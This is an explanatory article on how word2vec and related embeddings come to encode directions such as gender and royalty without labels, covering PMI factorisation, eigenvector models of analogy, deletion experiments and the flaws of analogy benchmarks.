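# How word embeddings learn dimensions of meaning that nobody labelled, and whether food and other domains work the same way

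## What does it mean to learn a dimension that nobody labelled?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer program assigns to each word in a vocabulary after processing a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The best-known program for making embeddings is word2vec, which uses a method developed at Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues ran it on about six billion words of Google News text in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Its only task was to predict which words occur near each other.

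Nobody labels the words a program learns from as male or female, or marks Norway as north of Italy. Yet researchers can draw a straight line through the finished vectors along which words run from male to female, and they can estimate a place's location from the vectors of the words in its name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) estimated the locations of thousands of places around the world this way, using word2vec and two similar programs. The vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. These rough estimates separate regions of the world well but are nearly useless within a single country.

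People often sum this up by saying that the model learned dimensions nobody had labelled. That can mean at least three things, which differ in how much of the result is due to the training and how much to the researcher who came later. Understanding the geometry helps to separate them.

### Words as points

Take five words and give each one two made-up numbers. (Real embeddings usually have a few hundred numbers per word, but the arithmetic is the same.)

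| Word | Vector | Position on the man–woman axis | Position on the man–uncle axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (3, 1) | −1.41 | 2.83 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| uncle | (4, 2) | −1.41 | 4.24 |
| aunt | (2, 4) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| cousin | (3, 3) | 0 | 4.24 |

Each vector is a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The usual measure of how alike two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It equals the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For man and uncle, the cosine is 14 divided by about 14.1, or 0.99. For man and woman, it is 6 divided by 10, or 0.60. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the cosine,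 so an arrow to (6, 2) has a cosine of exactly 1 with man.

Subtracting man from woman gives (−2, 2), and so does subtracting uncle from aunt. This shared difference is an axis, a direction along which some property changes, in this case gender. A word's projection is its position along the axis, calculated as the dot product of the word's vector with the axis, divided by the axis's length. Cousin has a projection of 0, halfway between the male and female words, although we didn't use cousin to define the axis.

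The example is contrived, since real differences of this kind are only roughly parallel, but two of its features also hold for real embeddings. First, the gender axis runs diagonally across both coordinates, so neither one stands for gender. Rotating all the points by thirty degrees about the origin would change every coordinate but leave every cosine the same. Second, the five points contain more than one axis. Subtracting man from uncle gives a direction that separates relatives from everybody else, with cousin now clearly among the relatives. There is also an axis at every other angle, most of them without any obvious meaning, so someone has to choose which to use.

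### The company a word keeps

The reason to expect a model to learn dimensions of meaning from text alone goes back to the linguistics of the 1950s. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the surroundings in which it occurs, and argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same sentences, while *lawyer* shares only some of them, because people seldom write about lawyers examining their eyes. The difference in meaning should therefore roughly correspond to the difference in surroundings. Harris recorded in a footnote that Y. Bar-Hillel, who suggested the oculist example, thought nobody could establish such a correspondence. Harris also denied that distribution matches some independent structure of meaning one for one.

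The British linguist J.R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Brunila and LaViolette's *What company do words keep?* (2022), a close reading of Firth and Harris, shows that Firth was describing only one kind of meaning among several. He always wanted to study words together with the situation in which people spoke them, including the people and objects present, while Harris studied only the language itself. Word embeddings are closer to Harris here, since the program receives the text without the situation.

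The best-known early computer version of the idea is latent semantic analysis. Brunila and LaViolette note that papers of that wave generally cited neither linguist. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues developed the method to improve searches of document collections, which fail because two people choose the same main keyword for a familiar object less than 20 per cent of the time (*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, 1990). They began with a table X that has a row for each word, a column for each document, and in each cell the number of times the word occurs in the document. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra, rewrites the table as a product of three simpler ones, X = TSD′. The middle one, S, holds a list of weights in falling order, one for each independent pattern in the table. Keeping the *k* largest weights and setting the rest to zero makes the product the closest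 approximation to X that *k* patterns allow. Each word then has *k* coordinates instead of one for every document.

Their small demonstration used the titles of nine technical memos, five on human–computer interaction and four on the mathematics of graphs, chosen so that two dimensions would be enough. Two of the five relevant titles share no word with the query "human computer interaction", so a search that matches words misses them. In the two-dimensional space, all five lay close to the query and the four on graphs did not.

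The method works because it discards detail. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom occur in the same paragraph, but both occur with "cars", and reducing the table to fewer dimensions moves "gears" and "brakes" closer together. Landauer and Dumais (1997) measured the effect in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*. They applied the method to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, then tested it on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. With about 300 dimensions it got 64.4 per cent right, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent. After a correction for guessing, it scored 52.5 per cent with 300 dimensions, 16 per cent with no compression, and 13 per cent with two or three dimensions.

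### Three things that "unlabelled" can mean

The word may describe the training, the search for an axis, or the naming of that axis.

Word2vec's training used no labels in any ordinary sense. The text had no annotations, and the right answers to the prediction task were the words that occurred nearby. Human knowledge did influence a few overall settings. Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand, such as Athens and Greece or brother and sister, and developed their designs to score well on questions about such pairs. Landauer and Dumais found their best number of dimensions by trying many on the synonym test itself. This influence seems minor, because a setting such as the number of dimensions cannot encode the fact that Oslo is in Norway.

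Most published work, however, relies on human input to find the axis. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), the gender direction comes from ten pairs of words such as she and he, or woman and man. The researchers subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, then computed the principal components of the ten differences, which are the directions along which they vary most. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) has axes for race, class and other social distinctions. It also describes how to sample many more from lists of antonyms, but acknowledges that this "still requires a commitment to an underlying conceptual dimension". In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024), Erk and Apidianaki call such contrasting seed words the standard method and report that it "does not always work well". Adding people's ratings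 of where words fall on the scale made the axes markedly better, but required more labels.

One exception comes from independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits a set of vectors, without labels, into directions that are as independent of one another as possible. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports a component, from word2vec vectors trained on the English Wikipedia, that orders words by gender. This is about as close as the literature comes to an axis that nobody went looking for. The result depends on the text, though. In vectors from another corpus, a component that grouped words for people (hiker, sailor, diplomat, businesswoman) did not order them by gender.

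Needing word pairs to find the axis mostly doesn't undermine the claim that the dimension was learned without labels. The pairs select a direction without moving the points. If ten pairs are enough to put hundreds of other words in a sensible order, that order was already in the vectors, just as cousin's position was in the made-up example. But the researcher can't say that training singled out gender, because it produced an arrangement of points in which gender is one recoverable direction among many.

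Naming an axis without labels is close to a contradiction, because a name is a human word that someone attaches to a direction. They can do this before the search, by choosing "she" and "he" as seeds, or after it, by reading the words at the far end of a component and seeing that they all refer to people. A language model could do this reading instead, but the name would still come from outside the embedding. Deerwester and colleagues wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors", and their search system worked well with a hundred unnamed dimensions.

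The defensible version of the popular claim is that a program trained without labels arranged words so that people who already had the concept of gender, and a few examples of it, could find a direction that fits the concept.

### Scoring an axis

A linear probe relies on labels more heavily than a method that uses ten word pairs. It multiplies each coordinate of a word's vector by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant to predict a number such as latitude. A fitting procedure chooses the weights from labelled examples. The weights form a direction in the space, so a probe amounts to an axis whose direction is fitted to the labels, plus a scale for reading off values.

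That freedom makes it easy to fit labels by chance. A probe with 300 weights can match almost any labels for 300 words, even random ones, so a good fit on the words used to set the weights doesn't show that the embeddings encode the dimension. Researchers therefore test a probe on items that weren't used to fit it. Barenholtz's figures for places, for example, come from about 7,000 held-out items per data set. Where labels are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the items into, say, ten parts, fit the axis on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been scored. The same problem arises when an axis is built from seed words or group averages and the words that defined it are also included in the score.

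Three measures recur in this literature.

- Spearman's ρ compares two rankings, for instance words by their projection and the same words by human rating. It is 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed order.
- R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0.
- Cohen's d is the distance between the averages of two groups, in standard deviations. If d is 1 and both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower one about 76 per cent of the time.

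This arithmetic doesn't require the items to be words. The training needs a collection of items and a rule for which ones count as occurring together, and Matsui and Ferrara (2022) stress in their survey, *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, that the rule can be arbitrary. Following word2vec, researchers have produced vectors for ingredients from recipes, for places from journeys and for online communities from their users. *Epicure* (Radzikowski and Chen, 2026), for example, cites word2vec's unlabelled gender and geography dimensions to introduce its study of food, though it notes that its own vectors also drew on data about flavour molecules.

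The precedent may or may not carry over to food. Harris's argument relies on the fact that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" rarely appear together but appear in similar contexts. Chicken and garlic often appear together in recipes, but they are not the food equivalent of synonyms. This leaves open what we can learn about an ingredient from the ingredients it appears with.

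## How does predicting nearby words produce directions of meaning?

Whether a recipe can take the place of a sentence depends on how training uses co-occurrences. In word2vec's main method, skip-gram with negative sampling, each step is simple enough to do by hand. It is harder to see why billions of these steps would produce a straight-line direction for gender, and the most detailed explanation dates only from 2025.

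### One training step

The program moves through the text one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours, called its contexts. With a window of two words on either side, "the old king ruled wisely" gives "king" four pairs: king–the, king–old, king–ruled and king–wisely.

Very common words would dominate the pairs, so the program first drops many of their occurrences. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, reasoned that seeing "France" near "Paris" is informative but seeing it near "the" is not. Their program drops each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, noticed that dropping these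 words before forming the pairs makes the window reach further, so it takes in more words on the same topic.

Each item in the vocabulary has two vectors, one for its appearances as a word and one for its appearances as a context. Goldberg and Levy suggest this is because words seldom appear near themselves. The pair dog–dog should therefore get a low score, but if dog had only one vector, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which is its squared length and can't be negative. After training, people usually keep only the word vectors.

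A pair's score x is the dot product of its word vector and its context vector. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the score into a probability that the pair came from the text. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88.

With real pairs alone, training would have a useless solution. Every vector could be the same, and long enough for all the dot products to reach 40 or so, which gives every pair a probability of practically 1. So for each real pair, the program also draws k random contexts and treats them as false. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 2 to 5 of these negative samples for large collections of text and 5 to 20 for small ones. For a word w, a real context c and random contexts n₁ to n_k, training tries to maximise

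log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·n₁) + … + log σ(−w·n_k).

Calculus gives an update that adds a small multiple of the real context's vector to the word vector, proportional to 1 − σ(w·c), and subtracts a small multiple of each random context's vector, proportional to σ(w·n). In the same proportions, it adds the word vector to the real context's vector and subtracts it from each random context's vector. Suppose king is at (1, 0), the real context throne is at (0, 1), the random context carburettor is at (1, 0), and the step size is 0.1. The score for throne is 0, so 1 − σ is 0.5 and the update adds 0.1 × 0.5 times throne's vector to king's. The score for carburettor is 1, so σ is 0.73 and the update subtracts 0.1 × 0.73 times carburettor's vector from king's. King ends up at (0.93, 0.05).

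Pairs that are already well classified barely change the vectors, since 1 − σ is then close to zero. No step compares king with queen, but each moves towards throne whenever it occurs nearby, and after enough shared contexts the two end up close together. Goldberg and Levy call this intuition "very hand-wavy" and say "We don't really know" why the method produces good vectors.

### What the dot products settle at

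Levy and Goldberg soon made part of the intuition exact in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, which works out the best dot product for each pair. Suppose the text contains a million pairs, with king as the word in 1,000 of them, throne as the context in 500, and both together in 20. If the two were unrelated, we'd expect 1,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 king–throne pairs. With five negative samples per real pair, the program will also draw king–throne at random about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times. So 20 of the 22.5 king–throne pairs in training are real, and the best probability to give the pair is 20/22.5, or 0.89. The dot product that yields this probability is log(20/2.5) = log 8 = 2.08.

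The same calculation works for any pair. The best score is

w·c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k,

where P(w, c) is the share of pairs that consist of w and c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each of them. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of how much more often two items co-occur than chance would predict. For king and throne it is log 40, or 3.69, and subtracting log 5 gives 2.08 again. A PMI of 0 means the two items co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they avoid each other.

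Training adjusts a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors so that their product is as close as possible to a huge table with a row for each word, a column for each context, and the PMI minus log k in each cell. Writing a table as a product of others is called factorisation, and this one is implicit because the program never builds the huge table. The prediction task is therefore similar to latent semantic analysis, which factorised a table of word counts in 1990.

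The match is exact only if the vectors have enough coordinates to reproduce every cell. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from the English Wikipedia had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion cells, while word vectors usually have a few hundred coordinates. The vectors can therefore only approximate the table, and the training objective puts more weight on getting frequent pairs right. Many cells are also minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, because the two words never occur together. Levy and Goldberg replaced the negative values with zeros and compressed the table with singular value decomposition. The resulting vectors were at least as good as word2vec's for judging which words are similar, but worse for analogies. So two compressions of nearly the same table can differ in how well they preserve directions, and the PMI formula doesn't determine which compression word2vec finds.

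### Which patterns survive compression

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) answers that question for a close relative of word2vec. The paper replaces the training objective with a simpler approximation that is accurate while the scores are small, gives each word a single vector, and chooses weights that stop frequent pairs from dominating. Training then amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit to a slightly different table, called M*. If r is the ratio of a pair's actual co-occurrence to chance, the PMI is log r and the cell in M* is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

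PMI and M* are nearly equal for ordinary pairs but differ at the extremes. A ratio of 1.5 gives 0.41 as PMI and 0.40 in M*, while a ratio of 40 gives 3.69 as PMI but 1.90 in M*. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity and a value of −2 in M*. This is why a least-squares fit to the PMI table produces poor vectors. It uses too much of its limited number of coordinates to fit the large negative values of pairs that rarely occur together.

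The best fit with d coordinates uses the top d eigenvectors of the table M*. An eigenvector gives every word in the vocabulary a score. If you compute a new score for each word by adding up all the words' scores, each multiplied by the number in the table that links the two words, every new score is the old one times the same number, the eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means that, across much of the vocabulary, words whose scores share a sign tend to co-occur and words with opposite signs tend not to. The top eigenvectors are the ones with the largest eigenvalues, and they reproduce more of the table than any other set of the same size. A word's coordinate along each one is its score (with all the scores scaled so that their squares add up to 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue.

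Karkada and colleagues also calculated when each pattern appears in training. When the vectors start out tiny and random, the spread of the words along an eigenvector stays close to zero, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is (1/λ) log(λ/s), where λ is the eigenvalue and s is the initial spread. If s is 0.0001, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 appears about eight times sooner than one with an eigenvalue of 1. The vectors therefore gain one direction after another until they have as many directions as coordinates.

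The proof covers only the simplified objective, not word2vec itself. With arbitrary weights on the word pairs, nobody knows which compression is best, and finding it is computationally intractable in general. When both were trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified version closely matched word2vec in the order of learning, the directions learned and the scores on standard tests, which is evidence that the result carries over. The strongest directions were topics, and the more abstract relations behind analogies took shape as training added further directions, so the phrase "a gender axis" is an oversimplification.

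### Words as bundles of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why the difference between man and woman should be parallel to the difference between king and queen. They assume that each word is a bundle of yes/no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, which they write as +1 or −1. They also assume that each attribute independently affects how often two words co-occur.

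In the simplest version, where yes and no are equally common, each attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1. The attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence by 1 + s if they agree on it and by 1 − s if they disagree. If royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender has a strength of 0.3, king and queen co-occur 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times as often as chance predicts, because they agree on royalty and disagree on gender. King and woman disagree on both, so they co-occur 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 times as often as chance predicts.

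Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. For two words with attributes a and b,

PMI = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …, with γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)].

Each attribute adds a layer to the table, and each layer has a single eigenvector, a list with +1 for every word that has the attribute and −1 for every word that doesn't. Multiplying the royalty layer by its list gives a royal word a positive contribution from every royal word and also from every common word, because there a negative entry multiplies a negative score. The gender layer adds nothing to the royalty scores, because the royal and common words include equal numbers of female words and the contributions cancel. The whole table therefore has one eigenvector per attribute, plus one that is the same for every word and drops out of any subtraction.

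Here is the PMI table for the four words. (The model also gives each word a PMI with itself.)

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.732 | 0.113 | −0.654 | −1.273 |
| woman | 0.113 | 0.732 | −1.273 | −0.654 |
| king | −0.654 | −1.273 | 0.732 | 0.113 |
| queen | −1.273 | −0.654 | 0.113 | 0.732 |

The words' royalty scores are −1, −1, +1, +1. Man's new score is −0.732 − 0.113 − 0.654 − 1.273 = −2.772, which is 2.772 times its old score. The other three scores are also multiplied by 2.772, so that is the eigenvalue for royalty. The gender scores −1, +1, −1, +1 have an eigenvalue of 1.238. After scaling, each score is ±½, so each word's royalty coordinate is ±½ × √2.772 = ±0.83 and its gender coordinate is ±½ × √1.238 = ±0.56.

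| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.56 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.56 |
| king | 0.83 | −0.56 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.56 |

King − man + woman is (0.83 + 0.83 − 0.83, −0.56 + 0.56 + 0.56), or (0.83, 0.56), which is exactly the vector for queen. The four words form a parallelogram however strong the attributes are, because the strengths change only the lengths of its sides. If royal words are rarer than words like man and woman, the formula gains extra terms, but each depends on a single word, and Korchinski and colleagues prove that the analogies still hold exactly.

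If royalty and gender were equally strong, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and any blend of the two patterns would also be an eigenvector. The principal components could then run diagonally between the two attributes, and neither component would represent gender alone. Subtracting man from woman would still give the gender direction. An unlabelled method can therefore fail to pick out a straight axis, and finding it may take a pair of seed words.

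### When attributes interact

Real attributes are not fully independent. "Queen" also occurs near bees and in the name of a rock band, contexts that neither royalty nor femaleness predicts. The simplest interaction to add is a third pattern that scores each word by the product of its royalty and gender scores, so "man" and "queen" score +1 while "woman" and "king" score −1. Adding 0.09 to the PMI of word pairs with the same score on this pattern, and subtracting 0.09 from the other pairs, changes how often the words co-occur by about 9 per cent.

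The new pattern gives every word a third coordinate, +0.3 for man and queen and −0.3 for woman and king. King − man + woman is now (0.83, 0.56, −0.9), and queen is at (0.83, 0.56, 0.3). The parallelogram misses queen by 1.2, more than the distance between man and woman along the gender axis. Queen is still the nearest word, but king is only slightly further away, at 1.26. If the interaction were 0.11 instead of 0.09, king would be nearest.

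In *How are linear representations learned*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give a formula for how much an interaction changes an attribute's direction from one setting to another. They studied neural networks that learn to tell apart objects with two yes/no properties, such as shape and colour, but the geometry is the same for word embeddings. If ν is the interaction's eigenvalue divided by the attribute's, the cosine between the attribute's directions in the two settings is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). In the four-word case, the cosine between man→woman and king→queen falls from 1 to 0.55, while the cosine between man→king and woman→queen falls only to 0.77, because royalty is the stronger attribute. Even a small interaction can therefore make a weak attribute's direction differ substantially between settings.

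The arithmetic can also produce an interaction between independent attributes if the vectors approximate the raw ratio of co-occurrence to chance instead of its logarithm. The ratio for two words is (1 + 0.6a₁b₁)(1 + 0.3a₂b₂), and multiplying it out produces an extra term, 0.18a₁b₁a₂b₂, which is the interaction pattern. Taking the logarithm removes this term. M*, the bounded table from Karkada and colleagues, falls between the raw ratio and the logarithm, as these figures for the original four words show.

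| Table the vectors approximate | Royalty eigenvalue | Gender eigenvalue | Interaction eigenvalue | Cosine of man→woman and king→queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 2.77 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| M* | 2.57 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Raw ratio | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

So even if attributes were perfectly independent, a program that learns M* would produce directions that are only roughly parallel. Word2vec gets most of the benefit of the logarithm as a by-product of its design, because its dot product gives the right probability when it equals the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real.

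Korchinski and colleagues tested the role of the logarithm by building vectors for 10,000 words directly from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, whose scoring has flaws, vectors based on the logarithm scored higher than vectors based on the raw ratio, and their score levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. The model also predicts this advantage. In simulations, the structure remained when the researchers added noise to the co-occurrence table, and when they kept only 15 per cent of the 4,096 words that twelve attributes allow.

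I think these checks support the arithmetic better than they support the picture of words behind it. The Wikipedia test compares overall scores, so it doesn't identify the attributes of English words or show that they act independently. The researchers also note that words with several senses, such as "bank", don't fit. Eigenvectors of real data may not match human attributes one for one. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analysed models that predict the next word and found a similar factorisation, with the strongest patterns learned first. In a small data set of sentences about organisms, one direction separated plants from animals and another separated mammals from other animals. But they found that not every direction had a meaning people could name, and that recognisable categories often corresponded to a combination of signs on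 several directions.

### Deleting the pairs

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether the program learns gender from sentences that mention both members of a pair, such as "the king and queen arrived". For each relation, they took a three-billion-word collection of web text, removed every sentence that contained both words of a known pair, and trained new vectors. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, so king and woman could not appear together either. They mostly used word2vec's other training method, which predicts a word from its neighbours. The table shows the percentage of analogies answered correctly.

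| Relation | Full text | Pairs deleted | Any two words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen, man, woman) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| World capitals (Oman, Muscat) | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| US cities and states (Toledo, Ohio) | 14.1 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Average of six relations | 51.9 | 43.7 | 41.2 |

The researchers call the overall loss marginal, but that seems to understate it for some categories. Family analogies lost only about 7 per cent of their score without the pairs, but nearly a quarter under the harsher deletion, which removed 2.8 million sentences. World capitals lost more than a third. One possible reason is that thousands of words share the attribute of being female, while Muscat's link to Oman concerns only two words. The errors fit this explanation. For Spain's counterpart to Canberra, the vectors trained without the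 pairs ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth, so they still placed the answer among large Spanish cities.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that the program learns each word's features separately, for example from the words about government buildings and city life that still occur near Madrid. In the attribute model, eight attributes give 256 words and a table of 65,536 cells. Deleting the co-occurrences of every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 of those cells, or 0.4 per cent. The gender eigenvector draws on all the others, including how often king occurs near "his" and how often queen occurs near "her". As the vocabulary grows, the eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the effect of the deletion grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on the Wikipedia table by setting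 the pairs' entries to zero, and the scores barely fell. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the vectors for the months of the year also kept their layout when all sentences mentioning two months were removed.

### Earlier explanations

Mikolov and colleagues sketched a first explanation in 2013. Because the scores are logarithms, adding two word vectors multiplies the probabilities of their contexts, so the sum favours contexts that suit both words. That is why Russian + river ends up near Volga River. In 2019, Allen and Hospedales based their explanation on the related idea of paraphrase, in which king is close to man plus some other words if together those words predict roughly the same contexts as king. Their theory makes fewer assumptions about the vector space than some rival theories.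 It explains when a particular sum should work, but is less helpful in explaining why one direction should work for a whole class of words.

The argument associated with GloVe, a program that fits vectors directly to co-occurrence counts, compares how often a word occurs near each of two others. Suppose "dress" occurs more often near queen than near king, and more often near woman than near man by the same factor. If the two ratios match for every word in the vocabulary, the PMI differences are equal and the analogy follows. The ratios match in the four-word model, where a female context word has a ratio of 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, both for king against queen and for man against woman. Korchinski and colleagues object that the argument doesn't establish how nearly equal the ratios are in real text, how many dimensions the vectors need, or which analogies the program learns first. They offer a reason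 for the ratios to match, but it assumes that the attributes are independent.

Arora and colleagues proposed in 2016 that text comes from a random walk through a hidden space of meanings, in which words near the walk's current position are more likely to appear. If the word vectors are spread evenly in every direction, the dot product of two vectors approximates the words' PMI, and errors in the co-occurrence ratios have little effect. Korchinski and colleagues reject this assumption because it implies that the leading eigenvalues are all equal. In Wikipedia, these eigenvalues vary widely, and the leading eigenvectors already separate words by meaning.

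*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) cites a theorem about analogies that Ethayarajh and colleagues had proved a year earlier. The theorem uses a score for each pair of words, which is their PMI plus the logarithm of how often they occur together. If the vectors reproduce the table without error, king − man + woman equals queen exactly when the four words lie in one plane, king and queen have the same score as man and woman, and king and man have the same score as queen and woman. Vectors with a few hundred coordinates don't reproduce the table without error, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The deletion experiments raise a further difficulty, because a pair that never occurs together has no finite score, yet most family analogies survived the removal of every sentence in which the paired words occurred together.

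## Does "king − man + woman = queen" prove that the directions exist?

If royalty and gender affect co-occurrence independently, the vectors for man, woman, king and queen should form a parallelogram. The best-known evidence that real vectors do this comes from analogy questions. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program finds the word whose vector is nearest to king − man + woman. Psychologists proposed a parallelogram model of analogy in 1973, before word embeddings existed (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*).

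### The questions and the first scores

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig made the king and queen example famous in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). They took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of program than word2vec, which they trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" To answer this one, they scaled the vectors to length 1, computed saw − see + return, and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. Their best vectors answered 39.6 per cent of the questions correctly, including 62 per cent of those on verbs and 24 per cent of those on adjectives. Guessing at random would get a small fraction of one per cent right.

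In the same year, Mikolov and colleagues at Google built the larger set that became the standard. They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations and combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Five relations cover facts and meaning (common capitals, all capitals, currencies, cities in states, and male and female family words) and have 8,869 questions in total. The other nine cover grammar, such as plurals and past tenses, and have 10,675. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong. The search also skips the three words in the question, which turned out to matter a great deal.

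Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 coordinates, trained on the full Google News text, scored 66 per cent on the factual questions and 65 per cent on grammar. When trained on a smaller text, skip-gram scored 55 per cent on the factual questions and 59 per cent on grammar, while the recurrent network scored 9 and 36 per cent. In the published sample answers, the vectors completed "France is to Paris as Italy is to" with Rome, but they completed "Japan is to sushi as France is to" with tapas.

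These averages combine relations with very different accuracies. In *Word2Vec*, Church (2016) scored Google's published news vectors on each relation separately. Accuracy was 91 per cent on comparatives (young, younger), 85 per cent on family words and 79 per cent on world capitals, but 35 per cent on currencies and 29 per cent on adverbs (usual, usually). It was 1 per cent on 190 analogies adapted from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One of these was "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy".

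The overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions. Capitals account for 5,030 of the 8,869 factual questions (57 per cent), and gender for only 506. Those 506 come from 23 word pairs, each combined with the other 22, so they provide much less evidence than 506 independent questions would.

### The plot of countries and capitals

Mikolov and colleagues also published a widely reproduced plot of countries and their capitals. They reduced 1,000-coordinate skip-gram vectors to the first two principal components and drew a line from each country to its capital. The lines run in roughly the same direction. According to the caption, nobody had told the program what a capital city is.

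Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, objects that such a picture is easy to produce from any two groups of words that form separate clusters, because the first principal component follows the gap between them. Suppose the clusters are ten units apart and every word lies within one unit above or below the middle of its cluster. Then no line from a country to a capital tilts by more than about 11 degrees, even if it joins France to Beijing. The picture is good evidence that countries and capitals occupy different regions, but weak evidence that the step from France to Paris matches the step from China to Beijing.

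### Letting the question's words be answers

The rule against repeating a word from the question can produce a correct answer from vectors that contain no relevant direction. Korchinski and colleagues point out that if the vectors in the four-word model have too few coordinates to include gender, king and queen have the same vector, and so do man and woman. King − man + woman then equals the vector that king and queen share. The rule excludes king, so the answer is queen, although the vectors don't distinguish male from female.

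Something similar happens in real vectors. When all vectors have length 1, ranking words by closeness to king − man + woman gives the same order as ranking them by their cosine with king, plus their cosine with woman, minus their cosine with man. Church gives queen's cosines in the Google News vectors as 0.65 with king, 0.32 with woman and 0.17 with man, so queen scores 0.80. King's cosine with itself is 1, so king scores higher than queen unless its cosine with man exceeds its cosine with woman by more than 0.20.

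*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed the rule and ran the Google questions on skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. In 93 per cent of cases the nearest word was the start word, to which the method adds the difference (king, in this example). Schluter repeated the test with GloVe vectors, and *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated it with the Google News vectors. The table shows the percentage of Google questions answered correctly.

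| Vectors and method | Question's words excluded | Any word allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 50 coordinates (Schluter) | 46 | 30 |
| GloVe, 300 coordinates (Schluter) | 72 | 19 |
| Google News (Nissim and colleagues) | 74 | 21 |
| Google News, multiplying (Nissim and colleagues) | 75 | 47 |

The last row uses a different formula, which multiplies a candidate's similarities to king and woman and divides by its similarity to man. This prevents one large similarity, such as king's with itself, from outweighing the others. It recovers many of the answers, so the drop from 74 to 21 is partly due to the original formula.

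Nissim and colleagues wanted to correct a misreading of well-known examples of gender bias. The standard software cannot return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" because it excludes words that appear in the question. When they removed this restriction, the software returned "doctor".

### How much the neighbours explain

Even with the rule in place, a right answer may depend little on the difference between man and woman. Linzen tested this by ignoring the example pair and returning the start word's nearest neighbour. This gave the right plural 70 per cent of the time, because the nearest word to "banana" is often "bananas". Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Over all the relations, the nearest neighbour alone scored about 24 per cent and the full method 60 per cent. So the example pair does help, but how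 much varies widely between relations.

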